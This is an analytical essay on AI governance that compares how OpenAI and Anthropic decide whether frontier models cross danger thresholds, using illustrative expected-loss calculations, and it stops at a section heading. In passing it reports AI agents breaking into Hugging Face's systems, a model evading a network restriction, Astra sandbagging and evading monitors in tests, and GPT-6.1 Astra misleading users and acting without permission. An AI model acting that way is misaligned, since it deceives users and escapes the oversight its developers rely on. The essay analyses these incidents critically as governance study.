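# Who should decide whether a frontier AI model has crossed a danger threshold

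## What has to be decided, and who could decide it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Definitions of the boundary differ slightly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes only models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The companies that train these models, or developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

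A model that helps a researcher troubleshoot a laboratory procedure may also help someone make a pathogen, and a model that finds software flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker. Since September 2023, developers have responded by publishing safety frameworks, which tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Anthropic (2026), whose Responsible Scaling Policy came first, calls the idea a conditional or "if-then" commitment. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, for example in the biology needed to make weapons, the company must add stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model).

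Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Nine elements recur across the frameworks, and six of the twelve frameworks contain all nine.

| Element | What it covers | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new protections | 9 |
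| Model weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on who can use the model and for what | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the developer will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the developer will stop further work on a model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
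| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight of the framework | 12 |
| Updates | How the developer revises the framework | 12 |

All twelve developers promise some form of accountability, but only seven commit to tests that draw out everything a model can do. These counts show whether a topic appears, not how firm the promise is. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, graded the leading companies and found that even their newer, fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clarity about who decides.

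That last gap also matters outside the companies, because California, New York and the EU have all drawn on these frameworks for their own rules, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research institute GovAI. Under the EU AI Act, the developer judges first and the European Commission can overrule it. Who should decide was still an open question in late 2026. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building anything more powerful, and someone would have to judge whether they had done so.

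### A threshold up close

Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares several types of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a figure that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as a proxy for capability. Anyone can check such a number, but a model's size doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm itself. This is closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for frontier AI. Most developers use capability thresholds as a compromise. These describe a level of dangerous ability at which a framework or law requires more protection.

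OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means beyond what the same person could have got from tools available in 2021. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must tighten its security and put safeguards against misuse in place before outside release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard. This wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI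 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A threshold like this requires two judgments. The threshold determination is the formal finding on whether a model has crossed it. The safeguard determination is the finding that the protections in place are enough for release or further training. To make the second judgment, OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Relevant evidence includes how well the model's refusals hold up when users try to trick it, how fast monitors catch abuse, and how far the company can trust the customers who get access. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would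 suffice".

### Why the tests do not settle it

It is hard to tell from tests whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. One reason is that testers have to draw out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. OpenAI runs its tests at the highest available settings, on a variant that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps). It still treats any one-time result as "a lower bound", because users may find better techniques after release. It also lists sandbagging as a research concern, meaning that a model might perform worse under evaluation than in real use. A failed test is therefore weak evidence of safety. Passing a test is not conclusive either, because most tests only approximate the real task. For example, a high score on questions about laboratory work does not prove that a novice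 could do the work with the model's help.

The wording of the thresholds also leaves room for disagreement. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, reports critics' complaint that observers could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in an earlier version of OpenAI's framework. He contrasts this with a British government standard that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. It's doubtful that current thresholds meet this standard. The frameworks that METR compares use "significantly help" (Anthropic), "meaningful uplift" (Microsoft) and "uplift in reference scenarios" (Google DeepMind), and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* refers to whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. The frameworks also differ on whom the model would be helping, from someone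 with an undergraduate science degree to someone with only introductory biology. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's with identical test results.

Microsoft has a fair point when it defends qualitative wording on the ground that the science is young and flexibility is useful. Numerical cut-offs would make it easier for observers to agree on the score, but someone would still have to choose the benchmark and argue that the score reflects the danger. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that rules shift discretion to defining, measuring and verifying the trigger rather than removing it.

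The evidence often leaves developers unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic reports that its preset levels turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. An extensive laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. OpenAI had the same problem in cybersecurity. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that an upcoming model called Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI imposed stricter security controls and paused internal work on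 Astra that did not yet meet them.

Treating a model as over the threshold because tests cannot rule it out is a precautionary determination, which is sensible while safeguards impose little burden. Anthropic found that it could add its biology safeguards without undue burden, but it warns that the protections it had envisaged for higher levels might be impossible for one company acting alone. As the burden grows, so does the temptation to conclude from ambiguous results that a model is below the threshold, and it starts to matter a good deal who interprets those results.

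### Five steps and five candidates

The question "Who decides?" is too coarse because it covers several powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observe that different parties hold these powers with no structure to connect them. For thresholds, it helps to split the process into five steps. A decision right is recognised authority over one of these steps.

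1. Set: write the threshold, and so choose which harms count and how much help is too much.
2. Test: run the evaluations and gather the other evidence.
3. Decide: make the threshold determination and the safeguard determination.
4. Block: stop a release or a training run before it happens, even if the decider has approved it.
5. Overturn: reverse the decision afterwards, for instance by forcing a model off the market.

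Whoever sets a lenient threshold has largely decided every later case, yet people tend to overlook this step. OpenAI derives its thresholds from risk models, which describe how harm could arise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company 25% for outside validation of these models because it approves them entirely internally.

A decision to release a model can be blocked beforehand or overturned afterward. A company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access can withdraw it when misuse appears. But once a company has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies, so a power to overturn the release would do very little, and only a power to block it would help.

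Five kinds of people or institution could hold these rights. Company leadership is the default; at OpenAI, executives decide after receiving internal advice. A company can also share the decision with an internal safety officer, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Officer. A mission-bound body is a board, committee or trust with a legal duty to a public purpose, not only to shareholders. Outside evaluators are non-governmental organisations, such as METR, that test a model or review the developer's evidence. Governments can test models themselves, regulate developers, or order a model off the market. A good arrangement may well divide the rights among several of these candidates.

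Four criteria help in comparing the candidates. Information access covers what a candidate can see: the model itself, the raw test results, the version without safeguards, and incidents left out of public reports. Incentives are what it stands to gain or lose from each answer. Legitimacy is whether the people who bear the risk have reason to accept its ruling and some way to hold it to account. Capacity is skilled staff, computing power and time. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a similar list from theories of governance: authority, information, independence and accountability, with time as a constraint on all of them. The four criteria here omit authority because that is what the five steps divide up.

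Even a developer with full access to information can lack the capacity to interpret it. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in training and testing, but the company did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. An independent supervisor, meanwhile, may rely on the company it supervises for information, access and expertise. On a first look, then, no candidate does well on all four criteria. Executives know the most but also have the most to gain from a release. An outside evaluator has less at stake but sees only what the developer chooses to show. A government has the best claim to speak for the public but may lack the staff to form its own view.

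### How bias and information trade off

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows when each weakness matters. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model causes society a loss of 100 units, holding back a safe one causes a loss of 10, and the right decision in either case causes none. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 100p from releasing it and 10(1 − p) from holding it back. Holding it back is better when p exceeds 10/110, or about 9%.

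Now suppose the developer decides, and bears a fifth of the harm (the rest falls on strangers) but all of the cost of delay. It compares 20p with 10(1 − p) and holds only when p exceeds 10/30, about 33%. When p is between 9% and 33%, the developer releases models that society would want held, even if it is honest and reads the evidence correctly. At 20%, a fair stand-in for "cannot rule out", the developer expects to lose 4 by releasing and 8 by holding, so it releases. Society expects to lose 20 if the model is released and 8 if it is held.

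Competition could widen the gap, because a developer that waits may lose customers to a rival even where society loses little. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 as a reason for common standards. If the developer's loss from delay were 20 instead of 10, it would hold the model back only if the probability of danger were above 50%.

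A more accurate test can stop the developer's bias from affecting the decision. Suppose the probability of danger before testing is still 20%, but the test flags 95% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones. The probability of danger is then 83% after a flag and 1.3% after an all-clear, so the developer and an unbiased judge would both hold a flagged model and release a cleared one. Society's expected loss falls to 1.4, with 1.0 from dangerous models that the test clears and 0.4 from safe models that it flags.

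Suppose an unbiased outsider has a worse test, one that is right 70% of the time whether or not the model is dangerous. The probability that the model is dangerous is then 37% after a flag and 9.7% after an all-clear. Both are above the 9% threshold for holding the model, so the outsider holds it whatever the result, at an expected loss of 8. Society would be far better off if the biased developer decided using the good test.

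| Accuracy of the test | Unbiased judge | Cost to society | Biased developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | Always holds | 8 | Always releases | 20 |
| 60% | Always holds | 8 | Always releases | 20 |
| 70% | Always holds | 8 | Follows the test | 8.4 |
| 95% | Follows the test | 1.4 | Follows the test | 1.4 |

Bias therefore does the most damage when the evidence is ambiguous, and access to information is most useful when good tests exist. In this example, the change is abrupt. If the test is less than two-thirds accurate, no result can raise the developer's estimate above 33%, so it releases the model regardless. Anthropic says that quick tests in biology no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones, which seems closer to the upper rows of the table than the bottom one.

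The calculation probably makes the developer's decisions look better than they would be, because it treats the quality of the test as fixed. A company that runs its own tests and loses money with every week of delay also chooses how thoroughly to test, so its incentives can make the results less informative. The estimate of harm from delay is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks withholding a safe model does three times as much harm, for instance by delaying medical research, would put that harm at 30 and society's cut-off at 23%. On those numbers, releasing at 20% is the right decision. No evaluation of the model can show whether 10 or 30 is correct, and an expert tester has no special standing to choose between them on behalf of everyone else.

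## OpenAI: company leadership decides on internal advice

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision on a release after hearing from an internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI (2023) created that group in the first version of the framework, and the April 2025 version describes its role in detail.

### From test scores to a decision

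In general, a model reaches the High level when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical when it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. Cybersecurity was the field that mattered in 2026. A model is High in that field if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

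OpenAI starts with automated tests. It sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, with notes on how reliable they are, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside testers. The group doesn't have to follow the scores and is supposed to weigh all the evidence.

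A Safeguards Report covers the second judgment. Staff list the ways a release could lead to severe harm, match each with protections, and estimate how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. Under the framework, the group should keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

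Every recommendation goes to leadership, which can accept or reject it. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words has no ability to "filibuster". The wording is slightly unclear about whether leadership can reject a finding that a model has crossed a threshold or only the advice that comes with it. Since leadership makes "all final decisions", it can probably reject both.

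The advisers also depend on the leadership they advise. Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. The group approves the risk models behind the thresholds and reviews changes to the framework, but leadership must also approve those changes. Outside testers take part when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible. Leadership therefore controls the first four of the five steps (setting, testing, deciding and blocking), and only the board can reverse its decisions.

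An outsider could not easily tell whether leadership had overruled its advisers. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it does not promise to tell the public what the advisers recommended. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation.

### When a rival releases first

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements in response to a competitor. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same field. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

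Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. The clause concerns the level of safeguards and doesn't remove the need for them, so it is narrower than Fortune's summary might suggest.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that if a criminal can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards at OpenAI inconvenience legitimate customers and prevent few attacks. This only works if the rival's model is about as capable and as easy to obtain, and much depends on what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. Suppose the rival's model creates a 10% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and loosening OpenAI's safeguards raises the chance that its own model adds from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. The total goes from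 10.1% to 10.5%, which looks small next to the existing danger. Without the rival, the same 0.4-point increase would have multiplied the risk by five.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also weak if the rival has almost no safeguards. If every developer adopted this clause, all of them could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. OpenAI's leadership would judge whether the conditions held, and it would do so while a competitor was taking its customers.

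OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its main announcements on Astra. But rivals' conduct can affect a decision even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges safeguards. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later investigated the incident from outside. The incident affected everything OpenAI did with Astra afterwards, although Astra was not involved.

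| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who is on record | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to August | Pause some frontier training for two weeks | OpenAI, no individual | The Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | Treat Astra as possibly Critical | OpenAI, no individual | Early tests and expert assessments |
| 28 August | Restart a large training run | OpenAI, no individual | New safety and security requirements in place |
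| 1 September | Designate Astra Critical and find its safeguards sufficient | OpenAI, no individual | Further tests of capability and safeguards |
| 3 September | Release Astra with limits on cyber use | OpenAI, no individual | Safety results published with the release |
| 20 September | Halt training and evaluation of the most capable models | OpenAI, no individual | An agent's unauthorised internet access |
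| 28 September (reported) | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI; its head of safety systems explained the reasons | Poor results in alignment tests |

None of the four main posts that OpenAI published on Astra between 7 August and 3 September names a decision-maker or mentions the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework, chief executive Sam Altman or his designee must have approved the release. There is no public record of what the advisers recommended or whether leadership followed their advice.

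Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

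OpenAI reached the "cannot rule out" finding on the night of 6 August, after a few days of test results, and published it the next day. It then paused only part of its work on Astra, although the framework requires a halt to all development at Critical. This may have complied with the framework, since the finding was still provisional and the halt lifts once OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. But the framework gives detailed security controls only for High. OpenAI was writing the stricter standard while the model was already in training, and it alone judged whether the work met that standard.

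OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. When it designated Astra on 1 September, it quoted the April 2025 definition. It had announced the rewrite by then but apparently had not published it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed browser flaws. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two undisclosed flaws. In expert-led assessments, it produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

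That is strong evidence of capability, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published expert assessments describe only these two targets. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have read its threshold cautiously. Either way, it applied the more burdensome label despite the ambiguity.

OpenAI announced the safeguard determination in the same post. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse is about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 41%, and other filters and monitors might catch those requests. OpenAI also built a test that tempted models to attack surrounding systems rather than solve a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra in none. These improvements are large, but the framework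 gives no number for how large they must be. OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient while a new round of attacks on them was still under way.

OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to give defenders wider access later. The company acknowledged that this limit would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI had also promised to have government agencies test Astra, but the decision to release it remained with the company.

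OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which made the decision harder to assess. The monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote. Testers found that it could underperform on evaluations undetected when instructed to, and that it sometimes evaded the internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI replied that these tests were artificial and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

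Both findings can be true, but someone had to decide that better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring, and none of the framework's thresholds covers that trade-off. The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest, but objects that OpenAI defined and assessed the "Critical" level itself. Outsiders cannot tell whether that level matches another developer's highest level.

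### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a research model in training got around a network restriction and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's own monitoring caught it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. It resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

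OpenAI separately decided to shelve a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing.

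OpenAI held this model back over its behaviour, and nobody reported a new capability threshold as the reason. Altman said on television that the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gave the decision as an example of holding back a model to meet safety standards. The two accounts are compatible, but they support different conclusions about how much OpenAI sacrificed commercially.

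### What has changed in who decides

Two later documents add to the 2025 framework without replacing it. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. In it, OpenAI also says that it has made precautionary determinations. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

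The larger change came on 28 September, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI now wants documentation of this kind before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it regards a full safety case as an aspiration. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the argument, and each should be able to veto the run. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

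This is quite different from an advisory group that cannot block anything. If three people each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a problem, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. But these three work for the same company, see much the same evidence and share its interest in finishing the run, so the real figure is probably lower. A company may also prefer to appoint people who are unlikely to use a veto.

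The new guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal or external release, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For releases, the April 2025 arrangement appears to stand. In its November account, OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the framework requires the group to review every release it covers. The difference could be loose wording in a blog post. OpenAI's *Safety* news listing shows no new version of the framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November.

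InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the industry-wide limits it proposed in November partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The published perplexity values come from internal code that others cannot check. OpenAI said society should decide how far AI should surpass people, but did not say how anyone would enforce the limits.

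### Speed and information

One argument for letting company leadership decide is speed, and events in 2026 partly support it. OpenAI restricted its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face incident and acted on the Astra results within about a day. An outside body that had to request the evidence and convene a meeting would have been slower.

But the fastest responses don't need the chief executive either. Under the monitoring rules announced in August, safety, security and research staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI's Control Room system, introduced in November, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and an automated monitor can trigger it. Approving a release takes much longer. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to declaring Astra's safeguards sufficient,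 and an outside reviewer with good access could have worked alongside it for most of that time. Speed is therefore a good reason to let people inside the company stop a model without waiting for permission, but a weak reason to let them release one without anyone else's agreement.

OpenAI's leaders also had less complete information than the argument assumes. Before the incident, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and evaluation in which models used tools. Between May and July, it also missed the significance of the network traffic. These gaps suggest that leaders can have a right to see everything and still not know what their systems are doing.

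OpenAI's leaders also depend on the staff who prepare the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. Even so, leadership can reorganise the people who supply its evidence, which an outside decision-maker could not do.

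### What the pauses prove about incentives

OpenAI reported that the pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It also said that it stopped training in September without knowing whether its competitors applied comparable standards. Leaders who cared only about releasing models quickly would have tried to avoid at least some of this.

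Still, an incident changes a company's incentives as well as its beliefs. In the earlier illustration, a developer that bears a fifth of the harm releases a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous, because it expects to lose 4 by releasing and 8 by waiting. Suppose a public break-in, with lawsuits and regulatory action likely to follow, raises the developer's share of any further harm to half. It now expects to lose 10 by releasing and still 8 by waiting, so it waits. Honest leaders who learned that their models were more dangerous than they had thought would also wait, so we can't tell from the July pause which explanation is right.

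Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California later sued, alleging 80 incidents and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, but they make another incident more damaging for OpenAI.

The September pause is somewhat better evidence of good judgment, because OpenAI found the problem itself and GPT-6.1 Astra had caused no public incident of its own. But the pause came after two months of public scrutiny, and shelving the model was a fairly easy decision, since its predecessor had been out for less than a month and a model that misleads its users is a poor product. The restrictions on Astra's cyber abilities are stronger evidence, because they denied paying customers something useful to protect strangers.

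The hardest test would be a model that customers love, behaves well in ordinary use, and has a modest chance of helping someone cause a disaster. Nothing OpenAI withheld in 2026 clearly fits that description. Astra comes closest, and OpenAI released it after a few weeks' delay with protections its leadership had judged sufficient. That may well have been the right decision, but the framework would have given the head of safety no power to stop the release if they had disagreed.

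## Anthropic: an internal safety officer shares the decision

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to make sure the company follows its safety framework. Together they judge whether the evidence on risk is good enough and whether a model can go ahead. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, so on paper Anthropic's officer has considerably more power.

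Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists the officer's duties. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, proposes changes to the policy, and makes sure the company spends enough to carry it out. The officer also handles reports of violations and interprets the policy when its wording is unclear.

No rule covers a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The natural reading is that both must approve, so either could block a release.

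### From draft to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It required staff to first write a Capability Report arguing that a model was far enough below each threshold. They had to identify the likely ways of causing harm, test for the skills involved, show that a realistic attacker could not draw those skills out, and forecast how much the model might improve before the next round of tests. If the argument failed, Anthropic had to take the precaution of treating the threshold as crossed.

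Anthropic then made the case in a Safeguards Report that the protections were good enough. The chief executive and the officer received both reports and made the "ultimate determination". Other internal teams commented, but usually to improve future reports. The two were likely to ask for comments before a decision only when the question was high-stakes. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, the reports and any comments with the board, which did not have to agree, and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy).

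The officer also had some powers that did not require the chief executive, such as ordering a full assessment of a model that had not improved enough to trigger one automatically, or limiting further training if a model was just below a threshold.

### Claude Opus 4: doubt counts as crossing

The threshold at issue for Opus 4 was CBRN-3, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them. That help is judged against what the same people could have done using online resources from 2023, with funding and up to a year to work. Anthropic admits this comparison is hard to make in practice.

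Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes tests of Opus 4, including trials of how much it helped people trying to acquire a bioweapon, probing by experts, long virology tasks, and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Based on these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in an interview reproduced by Longterm Wiki that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID with the model's help.

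Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It said at the time that it had not determined whether the model needed them, and that it might remove or adjust them if later tests showed that it did not.

This decision was much easier because Anthropic had expected that it might soon need ASL-3 and had begun building the protections before Opus 4 was ready. The protections include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. They block a narrow range of weapons-related content and use a moderate amount of extra computing. Anthropic also applied more than 100 security controls against theft, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

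The policy was less clear about how good the safeguards had to be. It required tests showing that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help, but it deliberately set no number of testing hours or pass mark. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the safeguards meet this standard. The public version is redacted, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

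Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that month. From 14 May, it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process the weights. The company reasoned that the main danger came from many users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model. That reasoning is plausible for this threat, but the change relaxed the standard shortly before Anthropic had to meet it.

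Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes. It had not yet written the ASL-4 protections it expected CBRN-4 to require, so doubt about CBRN-4 could have delayed the release much longer. Anthropic therefore had a stronger incentive to clearly rule out CBRN-4 than CBRN-3, although the same two people decided both.

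### What the February 2026 rewrite changed

According to GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 2.2 still required the company to stop training comparable or stronger models until it met the ASL-3 security standard. As a last resort, the company would have to withdraw a released model or delete the weights.

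Even then, a footnote in version 2.2 made an exception to the promise. Anthropic could consider lowering its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced the general promise with narrower ones. Anthropic had made four smaller revisions by July.

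| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Capability and Safeguards Reports | A Risk Report every 3–6 months on all released models and some internal ones |
| Who decides | Chief executive and officer | Chief executive and officer |
| If the evidence is unclear | Treat the threshold as crossed | Explain the judgment; no automatic rule |
| Board and trust | Notified before release | Notified after approval of the Risk Report |
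| If the case relies on rivals' risks | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Board and trust must approve the report |
| Promise to delay | Whenever required protections are missing | Only in two situations |

Both remaining promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, which can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead over its rivals, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk or no longer has the lead. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it has not matched them. If rivals are close behind with weaker safeguards, as they probably would be in a race, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

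Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones set the pace, and loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Suppose four developers each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses, the total falls from 8 to 6. Continuing would lower the total further only if that company's research and example cut the risk from each of the other three by more than a third, to below 1.33 points. That is possible, but no test of a model can show it, and the company that wants to continue makes the estimate.

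Anthropic must now also explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. In practice, the chief executive and the officer make that judgment on the public's behalf. The earlier question of whether protections kept risk at an acceptable level also involved value judgments, but fewer.

The board also has less opportunity to step in. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release. It must publish a shorter analysis for a significantly more capable model, but it has no stated duty to tell the board first. The trust gets regular briefings, so it won't necessarily be surprised.

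Some of the changes strengthened the internal checks. Company experts draft the Risk Report, and the two decision-makers now receive colleagues' criticisms with it. At least 200 employees receive the final version unredacted, which makes it harder to hide a weak argument. Requiring board and trust approval is also a better safeguard than OpenAI's competitor clause, which lets leadership judge for itself whether a rival's conduct justifies lower protections.

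### Two chemical and biological thresholds

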